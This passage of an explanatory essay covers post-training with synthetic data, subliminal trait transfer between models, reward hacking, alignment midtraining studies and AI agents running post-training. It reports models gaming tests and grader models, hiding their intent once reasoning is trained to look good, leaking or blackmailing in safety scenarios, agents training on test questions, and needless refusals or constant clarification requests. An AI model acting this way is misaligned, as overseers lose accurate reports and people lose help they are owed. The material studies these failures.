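Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than a cent from a model. At those prices, 10,000 comparisons would cost at least $10,000 from people and less than $100 from a model.

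Nguyen also values the control that frees a team from the average rater's tastes, but a teacher model has its own biases. Lambert quotes a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. A larger dataset tends to average out noise but not bias. If o1-preview often told writers to add an example, 10,000 of its comments would teach GPT-4o to do so more firmly than 100 would. Models also tend to favor their own writing when judging, so using the teacher to check the data could hide that bias.

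According to Lambert, synthetic data has largely replaced human writing in supervised fine-tuning, but AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and benchmarks still depend on people. Canvas followed this pattern. A model wrote the training examples, but OpenAI used human raters to judge the quality of comments because it found this too hard to measure automatically.

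Nguyen thinks diversity in training data matters more than volume. A few hundred comments on poems, business letters and computer programs would probably teach GPT-4o more about commenting than thousands on school essays. She thought that a lot of reinforcement learning on diverse data might repair the damage from examples that had collapsed into one pattern. She told Lenny's Newsletter that researchers were still looking for a general way to add diversity.

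Lambert is less worried about collapse. He says that it mostly happens when a single model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, and that developers can avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. A team that relies on one teacher has to get most of its variety from the prompts.

A team can read a small dataset itself. Nguyen also suggested paying people to check the examples or having another model do it. That model would need its own evaluation. The launch post doesn't give the size of the Canvas dataset. Nguyen's claim that little data is enough is most plausible for adding a narrow behavior to a finished assistant. By comparison, Tülu 3, an open dataset for training a general assistant, has about a million prompts.

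### Subliminal learning

Reading the examples helps only if the problem is visible in them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. As Nief, Fu and colleagues explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it may choose cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in open models.

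The effect seemed to require a teacher and a student with the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation. If both models start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step that makes the student better at imitating the teacher's numbers also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The student also picks up the teacher's trait because the trait depends on the same weights.

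In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the trait to a single steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. When they removed this direction from a teacher still instructed to love an animal, students trained on the numbers it generated showed almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

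Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a student model chose wolves in about 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. The untrained model chose them 9% of the time.

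Tang and colleagues dispute both limits. In their experiments with small models, traits passed to students even when the researchers trained all the weights, and even between models with different starting weights and architectures. The effect was usually much weaker in these cases. Among students with the same base model as the teacher, 97% showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student came from two different model families, only 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. A shared base model therefore seems to make the effect much stronger without being necessary. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences crossed between model families through filtered prose, which resembles the Canvas data more than lists of numbers do.

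These experiments show that reading every synthetic comment can't rule out a hidden trait, so a team also has to test the student model on subjects unrelated to the training data. They don't show that o1-preview passed such a trait to GPT-4o through the Canvas data. None of them tested Canvas, and OpenAI doesn't say in its launch post whether the two models share a base.

Testing only for the teacher's known traits may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one color could make a student favor related colors, sometimes more than the original one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to look for the acquired trait in the changes fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without access to the training data.

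## What the method offers for steerability and alignment

The refusal work on Claude and the training of GPT-4o for Canvas both improved steerability, meaning how reliably developers or users can direct a model's behavior. Alignment is a larger goal because an aligned model has to act acceptably in situations for which nobody wrote examples or tests. Subliminal learning also suggests that a model can learn things from its examples that a person can't see in them.

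### Safety and capability in the same training run

Nguyen's fullest statement on safety is the essay *Is reducing AI hallucinations a capability or a safety feature?* The newsletter's archive lists it under May 2024, but the essay is dated 17 May 2023, when Nguyen still worked at Anthropic.

Some of Nguyen's friends thought launching any new AI capability was morally wrong, because society might not keep up or rivals might copy it without safeguards. Nguyen shared their worry about powerful systems but disagreed with their conclusion. Treating safety and capabilities as opposites implies that more advanced AI must be less safe, and Nguyen wanted developers to build safety into increasingly capable systems. In the essay, Nguyen favors developing these systems in house, under controlled conditions, over shutting development down.

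Hallucinations illustrate this argument well. Latent Space lists SimpleQA among Nguyen's projects at OpenAI, and AI Engineer describes it as a benchmark of whether models answer verifiable factual questions accurately. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions like these. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 45. Model A gives more correct answers, but it also gives 40 false ones. Its developers could reduce that number by training it on more facts, which sounds like capability work, or by training it to express uncertainty, which sounds like safety work.

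The comparison also depends on the scoring rule. If only correct answers count, A scores higher, 60 to 50, and training toward that score would encourage guessing. B scores higher if each wrong answer subtracts more than about 0.29 of a point. In the Stanford lecture, Nguyen suggested a product, which nobody had deployed, that would use this kind of self-knowledge to highlight each claim according to the model's confidence in it.

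The argument is less convincing for abilities that can both help and harm. A model that gets better at finding software flaws becomes more useful to both defenders and attackers, which is why Anthropic used separate classifiers with Claude Fable 5.

The essay also compares alignment to complex games that can go on forever. It may be impossible to make a system robust to every adversary, so developers may have to keep adjusting it as capabilities and incentives change. The comparison fits post-training well, since each new tool brings new edge cases. But it assumes that developers will always be able to notice and correct faults. The essay doesn't answer an objection that a reader posted under it, that alignment work ends when AI is decisively smarter than humans because by then it is out of their control.

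### From example data to reward design

By 2025 Nguyen was emphasizing reinforcement learning tasks more than example responses. Nguyen told the Stanford audience that how a product works depends on how the team constructs its tasks and rewards. To train a model to work as a software engineer, for instance, the team has to decide what makes a good pull request (a proposed change to a program's code). To train one as a writer, the team might give it a drafting tool and a constant supply of news, and let it read for a week before writing. Another task could have a designer and a product manager with different preferences work with the same agent. It would be hard to write an ideal week of work as a training example, but a grader can score the result.

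The reward has to capture what users care about. Nguyen wanted models to ask meaningful follow-up questions without becoming annoying. If the reward counts useful questions but includes no penalty for interrupting, the model will learn to ask all the time.

Nguyen's claim that post-training has no data wall rests on tasks like these, but each one needs a working environment and a grader. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that AI can generate millions of examples to illustrate new AI techniques, but that doing so takes enough resources to slow progress. Forethought still expects progress to accelerate, so it disagrees with Nguyen more about the resources needed to replace data than about whether data runs out.

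When someone in the audience asked which tasks reward models can't capture, Nguyen couldn't think of any. A reward model learns from comparisons, and people can compare almost anything, so Nguyen hoped that reinforcement learning could teach almost anything. But earlier in the lecture, Nguyen had said that a model becomes "uncontrollable, almost" as developers add tools and teach it more.

Both statements can be true, because a team may be able to teach any one behavior and still lose track of how the behaviors interact. Ten behaviors form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and any pair could conflict the way Claude's lack of a body conflicted with setting an alarm. Comparisons are also limited, because they only help if the judge can tell which response is better.

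### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task. In Nguyen's example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests writes a function that skips all of them. Nguyen said the most common hack is to mislead a separate grading model into judging the task complete.

A simple calculation shows why this gets worse on hard tasks. Suppose that passing earns 1 point and that an honest attempt passes with probability p. A hack always passes unless a checker catches it, which happens with probability d and costs the model c points. The hack then earns (1 - d) - cd on average, and honest work earns more only if

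$$d > \frac{1-p}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, a checker has to catch just over 5% of hacks on a task that honest attempts pass 90% of the time. If honest attempts pass only 10% of the time, it has to catch more than 45%. Nguyen wanted to move training toward harder tasks, so the checking has to improve as well.

Raising the penalty helps in theory, but it also rewards hacks that the checker misses. Nguyen cited OpenAI research on monitoring models' written reasoning for misbehavior. The research found that developers shouldn't train that reasoning to look good, because the model then learns to hide its intent.

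Nguyen called for more trustworthy ways to verify a model's output and described this as an alignment problem. A programmer may not notice that a change introduced a security hole, and most people can't check a medical or financial analysis. This seems the most important safety point in the lecture. It also limits the hope that almost anything can be taught, since reinforcement learning can only teach what the grader can recognize.

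Even a reliable check of a model's output doesn't show what the model has learned. Suppose that training has taught one model to follow its developers' wishes and another to produce whatever its grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so it would be hard to tell them apart with ordinary tests. A high score in training therefore doesn't prove that a model has the values its developers intended.

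### Whether taught traits hold in new situations

A developer can say that training taught a behavior if the model shows it on new prompts similar to the training data. The fall in Claude's needless refusals and the Canvas results are evidence of this kind. To say that the behavior generalizes, the developer needs tests that differ from the training data in some important way, such as longer conversations or tool use. Calling the model aligned is a much stronger claim, because it covers situations nobody has tested, including ones where the model could gain something by misbehaving.

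In 2026 a team at Google DeepMind tested generalization in Gemini 3 Flash. The team started with a document listing desirable traits and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, invent realistic situations where each trait would matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to these situations with the trait in its instructions, then revised its answers in a separate conversation. The team then filtered out poor and repetitive examples and removed the instructions before training, so that Gemini 3 Flash would learn to show the trait without a reminder.

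All of these examples were single exchanges in which a user wanted difficult advice. The four safety tests were quite different:

- The model played a therapist, while another model played a client and tried to get it to confirm delusions.
- The model used tools under strong pressure to perform well, and could do better by breaking a constraint.
- The model handled emails while facing a conflict with its goals or a threat to its autonomy, and could respond by leaking information.
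- An auditing model spent five turns trying to make it violate one of the traits.

Fine-tuning on the synthetic conversations improved results on all four tests, by amounts Google DeepMind described as mild to significant, with little change in general ability. This is good evidence that a trait taught in one setting can carry over to others. The auditing test is the weakest part of that evidence, because the team also used the test to improve its method.

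The team also tried training on preference pairs, for which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rejected response without the trait in its instructions. Direct preference optimization, which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, mainly made the rejected responses extremely improbable instead of making the preferred ones more likely. This can happen because the method, like the reward models described earlier, only has to widen the gap between the two responses. A bounded version worked about as well as fine-tuning but was harder to tune, and the team didn't think it was worth using.

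Several failures are just as relevant to Nguyen's method. In one early attempt to teach a model good judgment about when to act, the team included many examples in which the model asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" No one could have found the fault by reading the examples one at a time, so the team built a tool that has a model look for patterns across batches of data, then counts how often each pattern occurs.

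Using this tool, the team found that many responses opened by validating the user's emotions. They suspected that these openings encouraged the model to accept delusions, so they removed those examples and retrained it. The share of responses with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, but the score on the delusion test barely changed. Synthetic data can therefore give a model habits that the safety tests don't detect.

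A model can also score well on a test of tool misuse because it is bad at using tools. Some models got worse at using tools because the synthetic data contained no tool use. A model that couldn't use a tool might invent a reason for not using it, which can look like a principled refusal. Mixing in ordinary training data reduced the problem.

Google DeepMind also tried midtraining, an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. It trained the model on synthetic blog posts, emails and research papers about a Gemini with the desired traits. This improved most of the safety results, often on top of the gains from fine-tuning, but only after weeks of failed attempts. The early midtrained models could name the traits when asked about good values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

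OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers compared three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, describing AIs that chose the aligned action in a difficult situation. They trained another on the same number of documents about AIs that chose the misaligned action. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which could have blurred the comparison.

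On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored highest and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored lowest, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were a little further from the training data. In chat tests, the two midtrained models had similar scores on all but two evaluations. The model trained on aligned examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misaligned examples did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both scored at least as well as the copy with no midtraining. Training on documents about alignment at all may therefore have mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well.

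When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. The tests included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI presents these as early negative results and lists several limits. It used only one set of documents, which may have been too small, and it added them at only one point in training. It also didn't check whether the documents made the models better at recognizing tests, which could raise their scores without making them more aligned.

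The two studies are compatible because they taught traits differently. Google DeepMind's most reliable gains came from conversations in which the model itself showed the trait, while OpenAI used only stories about other AIs. Demonstrations seem the better choice and are closer to how Nguyen's team trained GPT-4o for Canvas. But Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's models went through reinforcement learning after training on the stories. It is therefore uncertain whether traits taught by demonstration survive the kind of training that Nguyen now emphasizes. A useful test would be to follow Google DeepMind's training with a long stage of reinforcement learning and repeat the four tests along the way.

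Google DeepMind's results support the claim that taught traits can generalize. Neither study comes close to showing that a model is aligned, because a model that had only learned to get high scores from its grader might pass the same tests.

### Leaving post-training to AI agents

If models can write the training data and grade the attempts, they might also be able to run the whole process. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on one benchmark. The agents had internet access but no starter code or training data, and had to choose their own methods. The tests covered seven benchmarks and four base models with up to 4 billion parameters each.

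PostTrainBench is better described as a joint project than as Nguyen's or Thoughtful's own. AI Engineer credits Nguyen with launching it, but Nguyen is one of the paper's seven authors, and the two lead authors work at research institutes in Tübingen, Germany. Thoughtful supported the work financially, and another author contributed during an internship there.

The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' official post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers, since the untrained models reached 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt. A prompted baseline, which Nguyen advises using in product work, gives a better idea of what the training achieved.

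The agents improved quickly. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent scored 36.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the TrainExplorer system, which uses several cooperating agents, scored 39.02%. These November figures cover all four base models and use the official weighting, so they can be compared with the earlier ones. The best agent had closed about 36% of the gap between the untrained and official models in March, and about 72% by November.

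| Benchmark | Grader | Untrained models | Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | TrainExplorer (November) | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | Exact match | 1.5% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | Exact match | 20.4% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Exact match | 1.7% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Health advice | Another model | 9.5% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
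| Creative writing | Another model | 1.3% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average of all seven | | 7.5% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The weighted average gives more influence to benchmarks where official post-training produced smaller gains, so a point in competition mathematics counts about three times as much as one in function calling.

TrainExplorer works partly by changing one component of the data or training at a time and comparing the result with the previous version. This resembles Nguyen's advice on debugging model behavior. In a separate test with one base model, the average fell from 37.77% to 34.22% when the system was not limited to one change at a time. It fell further, to 32.51%, when the system could no longer plan its strategy from a library of research papers.

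The agents did best at function calling, where the target is narrow and a program can check the answer. They even beat the official versions there, but those versions also have to chat, write code and handle many languages, while an agent can sacrifice everything else for one score. In creative writing, the benchmark closest to Nguyen's work, TrainExplorer reached only half the official score. Difficulty in grading can't fully explain these differences, since the agents also did poorly at competition mathematics, where the answers are easy to check.

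Rank and colleagues also caught some agents breaking the rules to raise their scores, for example by training on the test questions. A developer who leaves post-training to an agent therefore needs tests that the agent can't see or change and that measure more than the target score. The developer also needs an independent check of the agent's data and code.
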